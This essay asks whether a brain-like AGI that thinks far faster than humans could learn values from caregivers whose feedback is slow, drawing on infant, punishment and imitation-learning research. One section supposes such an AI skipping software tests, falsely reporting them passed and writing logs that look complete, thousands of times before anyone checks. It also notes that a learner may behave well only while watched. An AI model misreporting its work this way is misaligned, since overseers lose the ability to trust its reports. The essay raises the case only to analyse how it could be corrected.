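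So a late reply can still teach, but possibly through a different system, and the learner may learn something different from it. It might remember that its caregiver disapproved of a lie without becoming any less inclined to lie. That the two systems differ in this way for moral behaviour is a guess, and Foerde and Shohamy's result doesn't settle it.

### How fast a learner could be before people fell behind

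If an AI that thinks k times faster than a human had the same response windows as an infant in subjective time, each window would be k times shorter in real time.

| Timing found in infants or brain tissue | At k = 10 | At k = 100 | At k = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-second lag that three-month-olds noticed | 100 milliseconds | 10 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |
| Two-second limit of the dopamine window | 200 milliseconds | 20 milliseconds | 2 milliseconds |
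| Five-second delay across which some infants learned | 500 milliseconds | 50 milliseconds | 5 milliseconds |

*Human turn-taking development* provides a figure for how fast parents are. Researchers who study conversations with babies count a mother's reply as contingent if it comes within one second, or within three in some studies, and the fastest replies take about 200 milliseconds. The highest k at which a caregiver can keep up is the length of the window divided by the time the reply takes:

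highest k = window ÷ reply time

If the caregiver replies in 200 milliseconds, k can be at most 10 with a two-second window and 25 with a five-second window. But only a smile or a touch can be that quick. If a caregiver needs a full second to see what the learner has done and react, the two-second window allows a k of only 2. A considered answer takes too long even for a learner that thinks at human speed.

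At k = 1,000, a child's two-second window would shrink to two milliseconds, which is too short for any caregiver to respond. Sound takes nearly three milliseconds to travel one metre, so a caregiver's voice would arrive too late from a metre away even if she spoke at the moment the learner acted. Cannell's hundred copies at k = 1 would not have this problem, because each copy would have the same two seconds as a child.

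### What designers could change

The table assumes that the AI copies the brain's windows and that they speed up along with everything else, but designers might not want to copy them. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* attributes the limits of the dopamine window to how quickly a molecule called cyclic AMP builds up and breaks down in the thin branches of a neuron. In a brain-like AGI, the equivalent limits would be set in a program, and somebody could change them.

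Developers might have to change the AI's learning window even if they had never heard of caregivers. *A New Framework for Cortico-Striatal Plasticity* points out that the delay between an action and its result depends largely on physics, and that animals can still learn when it lasts one or two seconds or longer. That delay doesn't shrink when the learner thinks faster. If a robot body knocks a cup off a table, the cup takes about 0.4 seconds to hit the floor, which is between six and seven minutes for a mind at k = 1,000. A fast AI with a two-second window could never learn from the crash that it shouldn't push cups. Developers would notice that failure at once, and fixing it might also help the AI learn from slow human responses. But if they raised the AI in a simulated world that ran at the AI's speed, cups would fall within the window and only people would be too slow.

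Lengthening the trace makes credit less precise. At k = 1,000, τ would have to be 2,000 subjective seconds, or about 33 minutes, for as much of the trace to remain after a one-second reply as in the k = 1 example. If the learner does one thing per subjective second, a two-second trace gives most of the credit to the last two or three things it did, while a 33-minute trace spreads the credit over a couple of thousand. A caregiver's smile at a truthful answer would then also strengthen whatever else the learner had recently done. These accidental effects would cancel out over enough smiles, leaving truthfulness strengthened, but a fast learner doesn't get many smiles.

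A record of each action would be more precise. The AI could log what it did, when it did it and what it was perceiving at the time, and the caregiver could attach a judgment to one entry. The AI could then learn from that entry as if the judgment had come right after the action. Current AI training already links late judgments to stored behaviour in a similar way, though it has problems of its own. A record deals with the credit assignment part of the mismatch well if the caregiver picks the right entry, but she may not know which of several thousand actions led to the one she objects to.

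Quick replies do more for an infant than solve credit assignment. Suárez-Rivera and Lockman propose five ways in which a timely response helps a baby learn. The response builds on what the baby is already attending to, combines sights with sounds and touch, keeps the baby engaged so that the exchange continues, helps link events in memory, and teaches the baby how people communicate. A record could link events instead, but it helps much less with the back-and-forth, because the learner must choose its next action before it hears the response to its last one.

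The learner's state of attention also matters. Wass and colleagues describe recordings of a brain rhythm associated with self-directed attention in infants. The rhythm was stronger in the one or two seconds before an infant led an adult's attention to an object than when the infant followed the adult's gaze. They suggest that by pointing or looking, infants let adults know when they are ready to learn. A caregiver who names the object half an hour later has missed that moment. Developers could save the AI's whole state when it asks a question and restore it when the answer is ready. But the restored copy would lack whatever the original had learned in the meantime, and someone would have to merge that with the answer.

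### From babbling to values

These experiments measured babbling, kicking, head movements, looking and word learning, mostly over a few minutes and in babies less than a year old. None measured whether a child became kinder or more honest, so applying their results to moral values is a large step. There are reasons to think that values depend less on split-second timing. Parents teach much of right and wrong after children can talk, when an adult can refer to something that happened earlier in the day. A brain-like AGI that had mastered language could also learn from such explanations, and would no longer need a smile within two seconds of what it did.

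Early timing could still affect values indirectly, by shaping whom the learner cares about. Wass and colleagues outline how infants may come to communicate on purpose. A baby first looks at things without meaning to communicate. Adults respond consistently, the baby learns to predict their responses, and it then begins to use its gaze to prompt them. If people respond too slowly for the learner to notice, it has no reason to start communicating with them. It may then pay little attention to a person explaining why lying is wrong.

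Infants also use contingent responses to identify social beings. Watson's two-month-olds smiled and cooed at the toy that reacted to them. *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors* describes later experiments with faceless robots and unfamiliar furry objects, in which young infants followed the "gaze" of things that had responded to their sounds and movements. In the toy car experiment, the babies whose car had responded to them paid most attention to the car, while the other babies looked more to their caregivers. A brain-like AGI with human social instincts might rely on the same cue. Byrnes's plan needs those instincts, including compassion, to attach to people. To a learner at k = 1,000, a person would barely seem to react at all, while any program running at the learner's speed could answer it immediately.

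## Can guidance that comes late still shape conduct?

Correcting a child hours after a misdeed can still work, as long as the child knows what the correction is for. Late correction might also work on a brain-like AGI that has learned to talk, which matters because its caregivers' replies will nearly always be late. But a fast learner might repeat a misdeed thousands of times before anyone objects, far more often than a child could in a few hours.

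### Punishment before and after the act

Much of the evidence comes from punishment experiments that psychologists ran between the 1940s and 1970s, mostly with electric shocks, slaps and scoldings. Their findings about timing can be useful without anyone copying their methods.

Moffitt (1982), in *Relevance to Delinquency/Deterrence of the Learning Theory Model of Punishment*, reviewed research on punishment to see whether juvenile courts could use it. In the animal studies, delaying punishment by five seconds removed much of its effect. In some experiments with longer delays, late punishment at first suppressed the behaviour as well as immediate punishment did. The difference appeared only after about an hour, when the animals punished late went back to their old behaviour, often completely, and those punished immediately did not.

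Harsher punishment may make up for some of the delay. Cohen (1968), in *Punishment*, shocked rats 0 to 28 seconds after a response that had earned them a reward. Even after a 28-second delay, stronger shocks had more effect, at least for some rats and over some range of intensities.

The best-known experiments on delay used puppies. Solomon (1964), in *Punishment*, described puppies that got a swat with a newspaper for eating horsemeat and a reward for eating pellets. Later offered only the horsemeat, they would starve rather than eat it. In a 1968 experiment, Solomon, Turner and Lessac swatted some puppies as soon as they touched the meat, some after 5 seconds and some after 15. All the puppies learned to avoid the meat while the experimenter was in the room. The researchers then left each hungry puppy alone with it. Those punished at once held out for about two weeks, those punished after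 5 seconds for about eight days, and those punished after 15 seconds for about three minutes.

The delay therefore mattered most when nobody was watching, which is a bad sign for a fast learner because it spends most of its time without people.

In Aronfreed and Reber (1965), an adult offered each schoolboy a choice between an attractive toy and a dull one, and told him off for choosing the attractive one. Some boys were told "no" as they reached for the toy, and others after they had picked it up. Later, when left alone with another attractive toy, the boys who had been told off as they reached were less likely to touch it. Walters, Parke and Cane (1965) also found that early punishment worked better than late punishment.

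O. H. Mowrer's theory of punishment, which Solomon discusses, offers the explanation that fear becomes attached to whatever the learner is sensing when the punishment arrives. If a boy hears "no" as he reaches for a toy, reaching makes him uneasy, and he can relieve the unease by drawing back his hand. If he hears it once he is holding the toy, the unease attaches to holding it, and by the time he feels it again he has already broken the rule.

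At k = 1,000, caregivers could hardly ever stop an act that the learner carries out at its own speed, such as sending a false message. They would have a better chance with physical acts. If the learner controlled a robot arm that took two seconds to reach for something, a person watching could sometimes say "no" before it got there.

These experiments are a weak guide to conscience. Aronfreed himself warned that most studies of punishment in ordinary children had them choose between a correct toy and a forbidden one, which shows little about suppressing something a child is strongly motivated to do. Moffitt also found no studies, in animals or people, of whether punishing one act reduces other acts of the same kind. A boy who learns to leave one toy alone may not have learned anything about respecting other people's property.

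### Bringing the misdeed back to mind

A signal can offset much of the effect of a short delay in punishment, even in rats. In one experiment, rats shocked 24 seconds after pressing their preferred bar were slower to abandon it than rats shocked immediately. When a signal came between the press and the delayed shock, the difference almost disappeared.

The signal seems to work better if the learner already knows what it means. *A Classical Conditioning Procedure to Control Suppression of a Rewarded Response Punished* reports an experiment on 60 people with alcoholism, in three groups of 20. All of them first experienced a tone and electric shocks, but only one group learned to associate the two. All three groups then learned a response that earned them money, and the researchers began to follow the response with a delayed punishment. In two groups, including the one that had learned the association,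 the tone sounded briefly straight after the response. The group that had learned the association gave up the response sooner. The other group that heard the tone gave it up no sooner than the group that heard nothing.

Words can do the same across much longer delays, because they can refer to something that is already over. Aronfreed proposed that late punishment can work if the adult gets the child to think about the misdeed while being punished. The unpleasant feeling then attaches to the child's mental picture of the act, and both return when the child considers doing the same thing again. Aronfreed thought this was one way people come to control their own behaviour without supervision.

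Andres and Walters (1970) and Verna (1977) tested this idea on children. Before punishing a child for an earlier misdeed, the adult reminded the child of it by describing or replaying it. With that reminder, late punishment could still make children less likely to repeat the misdeed. In Verna's experiment the delay was four hours, nearly a thousand times as long as the delay that had made punishment almost useless for the puppies.

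For a learner at k = 1,000, four subjective hours pass in 14.4 seconds of wall-clock time. A caregiver who noticed a lie and explained what was wrong with it in about that time would be about as late as Verna's adults were. At k = 100, she would have almost two and a half minutes. These limits are much longer than the two milliseconds that a copied dopamine window would allow, and people can meet them if they are awake and paying attention.

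Adults can also prepare the child in advance. Moffitt cites three studies in which late punishment worked better when someone clearly told the learner at the time of the act that it was coming. She also describes two clinical cases in which the punishment was imaginary. One therapist had a child picture his father's anger each time he thought about doing something forbidden. Another had a compulsive thief imagine being caught and disgraced whenever he felt an urge to steal, and his thefts fell by 90 per cent over a ten-month follow-up. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit Aronfreed's idea that a vivid thought can stand in for the event.

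Words also help with credit assignment. Moffitt gives the example of a boy who steals a car, enjoys driving it, takes it down a busy street full of police, gets caught, cooperates with the officer and is then fined. The fun came right after the theft, but the fine came right after the busy street and the cooperation. If timing alone determined what he learned, he would steal another car, avoid busy streets and stop cooperating with police. A judge can prevent this by saying that the fine is for the theft.

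A fast learner would face the same problem more often. Suppose it lies to a caregiver, regrets the lie a subjective week later and confesses, and her disapproval of the lie arrives just after the confession. Unless she explains what she disapproves of, it might learn never to confess. An explanation lets it connect her disapproval to the lie, especially if it remembers the lie exactly.

An explanation helps only a learner that can understand it, so it can't replace quick replies in infancy. A learner that understands why lying is wrong may still feel no reluctance to lie again.

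### Explaining who was hurt

Martin Hoffman, a psychologist who studied moral development, described how explanations might produce that reluctance. In a method he called induction, the parent points out how the child's behaviour has affected someone else, for example by saying that the other boy is crying because the child pushed him.

Hoffman thought that a parent must first apply enough pressure to make the child stop and listen, but not so much that the child thinks only about his own punishment. The parent then directs the child's attention to the victim. If the child feels some of the victim's distress and understands that he caused it, he feels guilty. He remembers the guilt along with what he did and what the parent said. The next time he is about to push someone, the memory and the guilt return. He may eventually forget who taught him the lesson and come to see not hurting people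 as his own idea.

This account suits an AI with human social instincts, because the feeling comes from the learner's own compassion and the caregiver only has to direct it. An AI without those instincts could understand everything it was told about the crying boy without feeling anything for him.

Speed might even help here. At k = 1,000, hours may pass for the learner before a caregiver points out that a child is crying, but the child will still be crying, and the learner can look at the victim for as long as it needs to. However, it may not recognise distress on a face that hardly seems to move.

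Hoffman's theory fits what researchers have seen in families. Krevans and Gibbs (1996) found that children whose parents used more induction tended to be more empathic and more helpful. Hoffman reported in 1970 that parents who relied on power and punishment at home often had children who broke more rules elsewhere. Such children may have learned to behave only where someone is likely to punish them. For a fast learner, that would mean behaving well only in the rare moments when a person is watching.

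Gershoff's *Corporal Punishment by Parents and Associated Child Behaviors and Experiences* combined earlier studies and similarly found that children whose parents hit them were more likely to obey immediately but less likely to have internalised moral rules. If that pattern is causal and carries over to AI learners, developers should be wary of making up for slow corrections with harsher ones, even though Cohen's results with rats might seem to support doing so.

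Cause and effect are hard to separate in families, because parents may reason more with children who are already considerate and punish more when a child won't listen. Gershoff, Goodman and colleagues note that most research on physical punishment is not experimental, and that researchers still disagree about whether it supports causal conclusions. The case for induction has the same weakness, since nobody can randomly assign children to parents who explain things.

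Records of individual incidents give slightly better evidence of cause and effect. Forty mothers of toddlers kept diaries for four weeks of how they responded to fighting and disobedience. When a mother combined an explanation with a punishment such as time out, the child went an average of 20 waking hours before fighting again, compared with 9.3 hours after punishment alone and 8.8 after explanation alone. This fits Hoffman's view that an explanation needs some pressure behind it, though mothers may also have chosen the combination at calmer moments.

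### When waiting helps memory

In schoolwork, delay does less harm and sometimes helps. Kulik and Kulik (1988) combined the results of studies that compared immediate with delayed feedback. Students generally learned more from immediate feedback on real classroom quizzes, but delayed feedback often worked better in laboratory experiments on learning the answers to test questions.

Butler, Karpicke and Roediger (2007) had students read passages and answer multiple-choice questions about them. Some students saw the correct answer after each question, and others saw it later. On a final test, the students who had waited remembered more. A common explanation is that people remember material better if they study it on two separate occasions, and delayed feedback provides the second. In a 2008 review of research on feedback, Valerie Shute recommended immediate feedback for difficult tasks and delayed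 feedback for simple ones.

These results make it more likely that a fast learner could learn facts from batched feedback. If a caregiver marks its history essay overnight, the learner can look up what it wrote and replace a wrong date. But a machine with exact memory might not benefit from waiting as students do, because that benefit probably depends on how human memory fades and strengthens.

A learner that lies successfully gets something it wanted, so every day without correction gives it more reason to lie. A student who writes down the wrong date, by contrast, gains nothing from the mistake and usually wants to know the right date.

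### Months of practice before the first correction

Suppose a learner at k = 1,000 tests software. Just after its caregivers go to bed, it skips a test, reports that the test passed and gets credit for finishing early. The caregivers discover this eight hours later. If the learner has done the same thing once every subjective hour, it has done it 8,000 times over about 333 subjective days without being caught.

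Exact memory solves only part of this problem. The caregiver can retrieve the first false report, show the learner everything it knew at the time, and explain who might have been hurt. The learner will know precisely what she means. But it also has 8,000 memories of the lie working, and perhaps a habit that no longer needs much thought.

The experiments on four-hour delays provide almost no evidence about whether late guidance can change an established habit, because the children had not spent the delay practising the misdeed and being rewarded for it. The research on schooling doesn't help much either, since students don't normally base their later conduct on a wrong quiz answer.

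The animal studies are more relevant. Moffitt reports that punishment works less well on behaviour that has earned large, frequent or prompt rewards. If the rewards continue, punishment suppresses the behaviour only partly and briefly. She found no equivalent studies in humans, but suggested comparing young people who had committed many offences before their first arrest with those who had committed few. She expected those with few offences to be easier to deter.

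More practice does not always make behaviour harder to change. Solomon agrees that strong habits resist punishment, but he measures strength by how long a habit survives after the rewards stop. In some experiments, animals that kept practising a response long after mastering it gave it up more easily when it was punished. The 8,000 repetitions are still a reason to worry, but we can't calculate from them how hard the learner's behaviour would be to change.

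A learner could also mistake silence for approval. Moffitt describes two studies in which children expected punishment for something they did, but nothing happened. They then did it more often, as if the absence of punishment were a reward. A caregiver may create the same conditions if she tells a fast learner that she will correct it whenever it lies, and then goes to sleep. It might be safer to tell the learner truthfully that corrections come late and that silence doesn't mean approval, though it's uncertain whether the learner would feel this as well as understand it.

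Rare corrections create a related problem. In animals, punishing every instance of a behaviour suppresses it much better than punishing only some. If the behaviour is rewarded only some of the time, occasional punishment can even make it last longer once the rewards stop, because the animal has learned to carry on through setbacks. A fast learner whose caregivers correct one lie in a thousand might likewise learn to carry on despite their disapproval.

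The animal work also suggests that a late correction should give the learner another way to get what it wants. Whiting and Mowrer rewarded rats for taking one route to food, then punished them for taking it, and finally offered a new route to a reward. The rats did not go back to the old one. Solomon concludes that even very mild punishment can have lasting effects when the learner has such an alternative. For the software tester, this would mean giving it full credit for reporting honestly that it had skipped a test, and none for finishing early. Telling it off while the false reports still earned credit would probably achieve much less.

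None of these studies deals with other habits the learner may have formed around the lie. Over 333 days, it could have promised faster work because it knew it could skip tests, learned to write logs that looked complete, and come to think of its caregivers as people who don't check. Giving up the false reports would leave those habits in place, and its view of its caregivers would affect how it took the correction. A complete record would let a caregiver trace the habits, but she would have to read it at human speed. If she spent an hour on it while the learner kept running, it would have another six weeks to add to them.

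## Could recordings of people replace live caregivers?

A fast learner could watch recordings at whatever speed it thinks, and they could show it a great deal about how people treat one another. Young children learn from video too, though usually less than from a person in the room. But a recording can't respond to anything the learner does, so it gives the learner no feedback when the learner treats someone badly.

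### Watching at a thousand times normal speed

Byrnes suspects that an AGI could do most of its social learning by watching people, with a little live interaction added. At k = 1,000, the learner could watch an hour of video in 3.6 seconds without a caregiver present.

Speeding up a video also preserves the timing of what happens in it. If a girl on screen falls over and her father picks her up two seconds later, the learner experiences a two-second gap. If the learner watched the same thing live, the father would seem to take 33 minutes. A fast learner could therefore watch people respond to each other promptly, even though nobody could respond promptly to the learner.

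Watching can be active. Byrnes points out that an onlooker can choose what to attend to, guess what someone will do next, and practise the action later. The onlooker can also correct a wrong guess quickly, because the video goes on to show what the person did.

Developers could also label the videos to mark which people deserve admiration, and adjust how the AGI feels about those people. Byrnes thinks people imitate one another partly because of an innate drive to feel liked and admired. We tend to copy the people we admire and adopt their values, and we may try to be unlike someone who annoys us. Parents can't choose whom their child admires, and a teenager may prefer a classmate who fails his exams and gets into violent crime. Developers could have more control over whom an AGI admires, though Byrnes says he doesn't know whether this would work.

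One difficulty is that admirable people sometimes behave badly, so a learner that admires a generous surgeon might copy her temper as well. Developers could label individual acts instead, but somebody would have to watch the videos at human speed. A hundred people working eight hours a day would need about seven months to get through twenty years of video. They would have to do it only once, since the same labelled videos could serve every later attempt at raising an AGI.

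### How much do parents teach?

Byrnes emphasises watching partly because of *The Anthropology of Childhood*, in which the anthropologist David Lancy concludes that adults rarely pass on their culture by teaching it directly. When they do teach, it is mostly to control the child's behaviour and seldom to pass on the skills the family needs to survive. Byrnes has the impression that people in Western industrialised countries do far more explicit teaching than most societies have, and often assume that children couldn't learn without it.

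Some anthropologists disagree. For *Teaching in hunter-gatherer infancy* (2016), Barry Hewlett and Casey Roulette studied videotapes of Aka infants in central Africa and found several kinds of teaching. The dispute depends partly on what counts as teaching, since spoken lessons may well be rare even where adults often point things out to a baby or show it how to hold a tool.

Even if Lancy is right, his exception matters here. An adult who stops a boy from hitting his brother is controlling the boy's behaviour, and may also be teaching him something about right and wrong. Byrnes thinks this kind of control has little to do with how parents want their children to behave as adults. That is plausible for an order like "be quiet", but less so for "don't hit".

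Children who get few lessons still live among people who react to what they do. A girl who learns to cook by watching her aunt will be scolded if she takes food meant for somebody else. Lancy's evidence suggests that an AGI might not need many lessons, but it doesn't show that the AGI could do without people who react to it.

### Babies who learned from people but not from DVDs

Babies gradually lose the ability to tell apart speech sounds that their own language doesn't distinguish. In *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003) tried to reverse this loss in American nine-month-olds. Mandarin speakers read to one group and played with them in 12 sessions of 25 minutes over four weeks. A control group had similar sessions in English. The researchers then tested both groups on two Mandarin consonants that English speakers find hard to tell apart.

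The ten babies who completed the Mandarin sessions scored 65.7 per cent, and the 11 in the control group scored 56.7 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Five hours of live sessions brought the first group to about the level of babies raised in Taiwan.

Other babies watched the same speakers, books and toys on DVD, or heard only the sound. Neither group did better than the babies who had heard only English, even though they heard about 50,000 Mandarin syllables, compared with about 33,000 for the live group.

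The babies may have learned less from the recordings partly because they found them dull. On a five-point scale of attention, the live group averaged 3.5, the DVD group 2.8 and the sound-only group 1.5. Attention can't be the whole explanation, because the DVD group paid much more attention than the sound-only group but learned no more. The live speakers also made eye contact, used the babies' names and looked at the toys they were talking about, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

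Kuhl and colleagues compare the babies they studied to young songbirds, which often learn a song from a live tutor but not from a tape. However, young zebra finches do learn recorded songs if they can press a key to play them. Perhaps a learner gets more from a recording that it controls. An AGI could control its videos too, pausing one to think or rewinding to see how a quarrel started.

### The reply or the screen

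Unlike a live person, a DVD is on a screen and doesn't respond. In *Skype me! Socially Contingent Interactions Help Toddlers Learn Language*, Roseberry, Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff (2013) tested these two differences separately by teaching new verbs to 36 toddlers aged 24 to 30 months. One verb, according to *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens*, was "meeping", a made-up word for turning a toy in an unfamiliar way. Some toddlers learned from an experimenter in the room and others by video chat. A third group watched a recording of the experimenter's video chat with a different child, so her replies weren't timed to what they did, like the yoked mothers' smiles in the babbling experiment. The toddlers learned the verbs in person and by video chat, but not from the recording.

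That result suggests that recordings work less well because they don't reply to the child. A larger experiment complicates this explanation. Troseth, Strouse and colleagues (2018), in *Let's Chat*, tested 176 toddlers. An adult put one unfamiliar object in an opaque bucket and another in a clear bin, then looked into the bucket and said that she could see a "modi". The children later had four chances to pick out the modi, so guessing would give an average score of 2.

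| How the adult taught the word | Score at 24 months | Score at 30 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the room, responding to the child | 2.64 | 3.09 |
| In the room, following a fixed script | 1.95 | 2.95 |
| On a live video link, responding to the child | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| On a recording | 2.18 | 2.00 |

Both age groups scored reliably better than guessing when a responsive adult was in the room. The older children also did so when the adult in the room followed a script and didn't reply to them. None of the other scores was reliably better than guessing, including those of children who got replies over a video link.

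Differences between the two experiments might explain their conflicting results. Roseberry's toddlers had a friendly warm-up with the experimenter, heard each verb 12 times and took the test on a screen. Troseth's toddlers had to recognise a real object after seeing it on video, and they took part before most families used video chat.

Troseth and colleagues suggest that toddlers learn from television to expect that people on a screen aren't talking about the viewer's surroundings. They describe earlier experiments in which two-year-olds followed directions from a person in the room about three times as often as directions from the same person on television. After five minutes of games and personal conversation over a live link, the children followed on-screen directions about as well as directions given in person.

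An AGI might not share this problem, since it could see everyone through a camera, whether they were in the room or filmed years earlier. But if 97 per cent of its experience of people came from recordings, nearly everyone it had ever seen would have ignored it, and it could learn the worse lesson that people in general will do the same.

### Children as onlookers

Most of these recordings addressed the child directly. The videos Byrnes has in mind would mostly show people interacting with each other, which may suit a viewer better. In *Third Party Social Interaction and Word Learning from Video*, 64 toddlers watched a speaker, either in person or on video, name an object while talking to them or to another adult. In both formats, the toddlers were more likely to learn the word when the speaker was talking to the other adult.

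This is some of the best evidence for Byrnes's proposal, but learning by watching has limits in very young children. *Direct and Observed Joint Attention Modulate 9-Month-Old Infants' Object Encoding* reports that 18-month-olds learned an overheard word only if the two speakers were attending to the object together. *Infants' expectations about gestures and actions in third-party interactions* notes that children of that age can already learn words by watching other people interact, but may only be starting to learn new actions that way.

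Older children learn more easily from a screen. Strouse and Samson (2021), in *Learning from video*, combined 122 comparisons between video and face-to-face teaching for children up to age six. Children taught by video scored about half a standard deviation lower on average, a difference psychologists call the video deficit. As Education Week (2020) put it, if children taught by video scored at the 50th percentile, children taught in person would score at the 69th. The deficit shrank by about half after age three.

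Some studies of preschoolers find no deficit. *Preschoolers Benefit Equally From Video Chat, Pseudo-Contingent Video, and Live Book Reading* found that children got as much from a recorded reader who seemed to respond to them as from a live one. Similarly, a brain-like AGI might need live people most at the beginning and could switch to recordings later.

However, young children learn more from video if an adult joins in. In an experiment by Gabrielle Strouse, described by the University of South Dakota, 88 toddlers aged 30 months learned words best when a parent took part, whether the video was live or recorded. *Does adult-child co-use during digital media use improve children's learning* (2024) reviewed such studies and also found a benefit, though many of the studies had small samples. A fast learner would need another machine as its companion, because no person could keep up with the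 video.

### What a network learned from one child's recordings

Machines can learn words from recordings of a child's life. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues, in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), trained a neural network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on and off between the ages of six and 25 months. The network learned to match the images with what people were saying at the time. When the researchers gave it a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

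In 2025, Vong and Brenden Lake extended the work to more than 500 hours of recordings from three children. Networks trained on each child's recordings again learned to connect words with objects.

These networks learned what a ball looks like, but the experiments didn't test whether they had learned how to treat people. The recordings are also limited as moral lessons because they can't respond to anything the network does. When a mother tells her child off for throwing a ball at somebody, she is responding to what the child did, and a network that watches the recording later gets no such response to its own actions.

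### How small copying errors grow

A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that an AI could learn a surprising amount about ordinary cooperation by copying children playing team sports at primary school. Researchers call this behaviour cloning, in which a program learns to predict what the people in a recording will do in each situation, then does the same when it faces that situation.

The program runs into trouble when it does something nobody in the recordings did. Suppose it has watched many hours of children sharing toys, and none of them ever snatched one. If the program then snatches a toy by mistake, it has never seen anyone give one back and apologise. Its next action is a guess, and a bad guess may take it even further from anything it has seen.

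Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell put a limit on the damage in 2010, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate. Let ε be the chance that the learner makes a mistake at any one step, as long as it is in the situations that the expert gets into. Let T be the number of steps in the task. If each mistake costs at most 1, then

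extra cost of copying ≤ T²ε

One factor of T is there because every step is a chance to go wrong for the first time, and the other because a single mistake can spoil all the steps that follow. If the learner makes one mistake in 10,000 steps and the task has 1,000 steps, the limit is

1,000² × 0.0001 = 100 mistakes

For comparison, a learner that never recovered from its first mistake would average about 48. That average is misleading because about nine runs in ten would contain no mistakes. In the tenth, the learner would typically go wrong about halfway through and stay wrong until the end. A caregiver who checked only a few runs could easily conclude that the learner was perfectly behaved.

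The limit is much higher for longer tasks. At 10,000 steps it reaches 10,000 mistakes, one per step, so it no longer rules anything out. Thinking faster also lengthens the task. If caregivers check on the learner once a day, the number of steps it takes between checks is proportional to its speed k, so the limit grows with k². Going from k = 1 to k = 100 would make the limit 10,000 times as high.

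### Correcting the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, that shows the learner how to recover:

1. The learner trains on recordings of an expert.
2. It then acts for itself, and the program keeps a record of every situation it gets into.
3. The expert says what the right action would have been in each of those situations.
4. The learner trains again on the old and new examples together, and goes back to step 2.

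If the learner snatches a toy in step 2, the expert can say in step 3 that it should give the toy back. The limit on the extra cost then becomes roughly

extra cost of copying ≤ uTε

Here u is the most mistakes that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert could recover within five steps, u might be 5, and the limit for the 1,000-step task would fall from 100 mistakes to about half a mistake. This comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because ε now measures mistakes in situations that the learner's own actions lead to, which may be harder to handle.

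u also depends on the kind of mistake. Handing back a snatched toy repairs most of the damage, but someone who discovers a serious lie may not trust the liar again for years, even if the liar behaves well afterwards. If a mistake can keep causing harm for the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than the old one.

DAgger also still needs the human whom the recordings were supposed to replace. She doesn't have to respond quickly, since the learner can finish a whole run before she looks at it. But if she needs ten seconds to judge each step, a 1,000-step run takes her nearly three hours. DAgger's theoretical guarantee requires a number of runs roughly proportional to T, the length of a run. A thousand runs would take her about 2,800 hours, more than half of the 5,000 hours of live company. Since the guarantee covers the worst case, an actual learner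 might need far fewer runs.

### Could better copying make interaction unnecessary?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that copying from recordings can work much better than the older analysis suggested. That analysis counted each of the learner's predictions as right or wrong. Foster and colleagues study a different penalty, called the logarithmic loss, that depends on how confident the learner was:

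penalty = log(1 ÷ p)

Here p is the probability the learner gave to the action the expert took. The penalty is about 0.01 if p is 99 per cent and about 4.6 if p is 1 per cent. Most language models already use this penalty to learn to predict text.

The next part of the argument concerns whole runs instead of single steps. If the expert and the learner start from the same situation, their runs are identical until the first step at which the learner would do something different. So the chance that the learner ever departs from the expert is the same whether one measures it on the expert's recordings or on the learner's own behaviour. If the learner can make that chance small by studying the recordings, it will rarely reach the unfamiliar situations where errors accumulate.

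Foster and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this chance shrinks in proportion as the number of recordings grows and doesn't grow with the length of the task. The learner's total shortfall can still grow with T, because a mistake can affect more steps in a longer task, but it no longer grows with T². To copy a task ten times as long equally well, the learner needs ten times as many recordings, rather than a hundred times as many as in the older analysis. The old limit still holds, but with long recordings and the logarithmic loss, ε gets smaller as T grows.

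They also prove that no interactive method can improve on this in general without further assumptions about the learner. In their experiments, programs copied a simulated walking robot and a player of the Atari game BeamRider, and neither copy got worse as the task got longer.

This favors Byrnes's proposal, but raising a child fits the conditions poorly. One condition is that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. A father may be patient with a tantrum on Saturday and snap at an identical one on Monday. With an expert like that, the number of recordings needed can again grow with T², and interaction doesn't always prevent this.

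Another condition is that the learner can behave exactly as the expert does. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that interaction probably helps in practice, and that their results may not account for learners that can't do this. The theory also assumes that the learner and the expert face the same kind of task. A learner at k = 1,000 would experience every night as an eleven-month wait for a friend to wake up and answer a question. None of the people in Byrnes's videos has had to wait like that, so adding more videos of ordinary people wouldn't show the learner what to do.

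But Byrnes doesn't expect his AGI to rely on copying alone. If it had working social instincts and made a child cry, it might feel bad and try to help, even if it had never seen a recording of anything similar. The instincts could guide it in situations the recordings don't cover, but they might also need correcting there.

The learner can watch recordings of thousands of families eating dinner without its caregivers' help. Caregivers would therefore do more good by using whatever live hours they have to eat dinner with it and tell it when it has been rude.

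## What is lost when human feedback reaches a machine late or in batches?

Feedback that comes late or in a few large batches can still teach a machine a lot if it still applies to the machine when it arrives. Engineers who train programs by hand already correct for human reaction time, and theorists have proved that a few well-timed reviews can work nearly as well as constant supervision for simple repeated choices. Both results would be harder to apply to a learner at k = 1,000, mostly because it could change so much between reviews.

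### Teaching a program with a button

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a way for people with no programming skills to teach a program by approval and disapproval. The trainer watches the program act and presses a button when she likes or dislikes what she sees. The program learns from these signals to predict how she would rate any action, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

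Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer makes credit assignment much easier. She can consider an action's long-term effects and respond soon after it, so the program only has to work out which of its last few actions she meant. In their experience, though, a trainer can rate individual actions when they come several seconds apart, but not when several come every second. A learner at k = 1,000 that took one action per subjective second would take a thousand in each of the trainer's seconds.

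When actions come too quickly for a trainer to rate one by one, TAMER divides the credit from each signal among recent actions. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the program uses a probability distribution of the trainer's delay to credit each action in proportion to the chance that she was responding to it.

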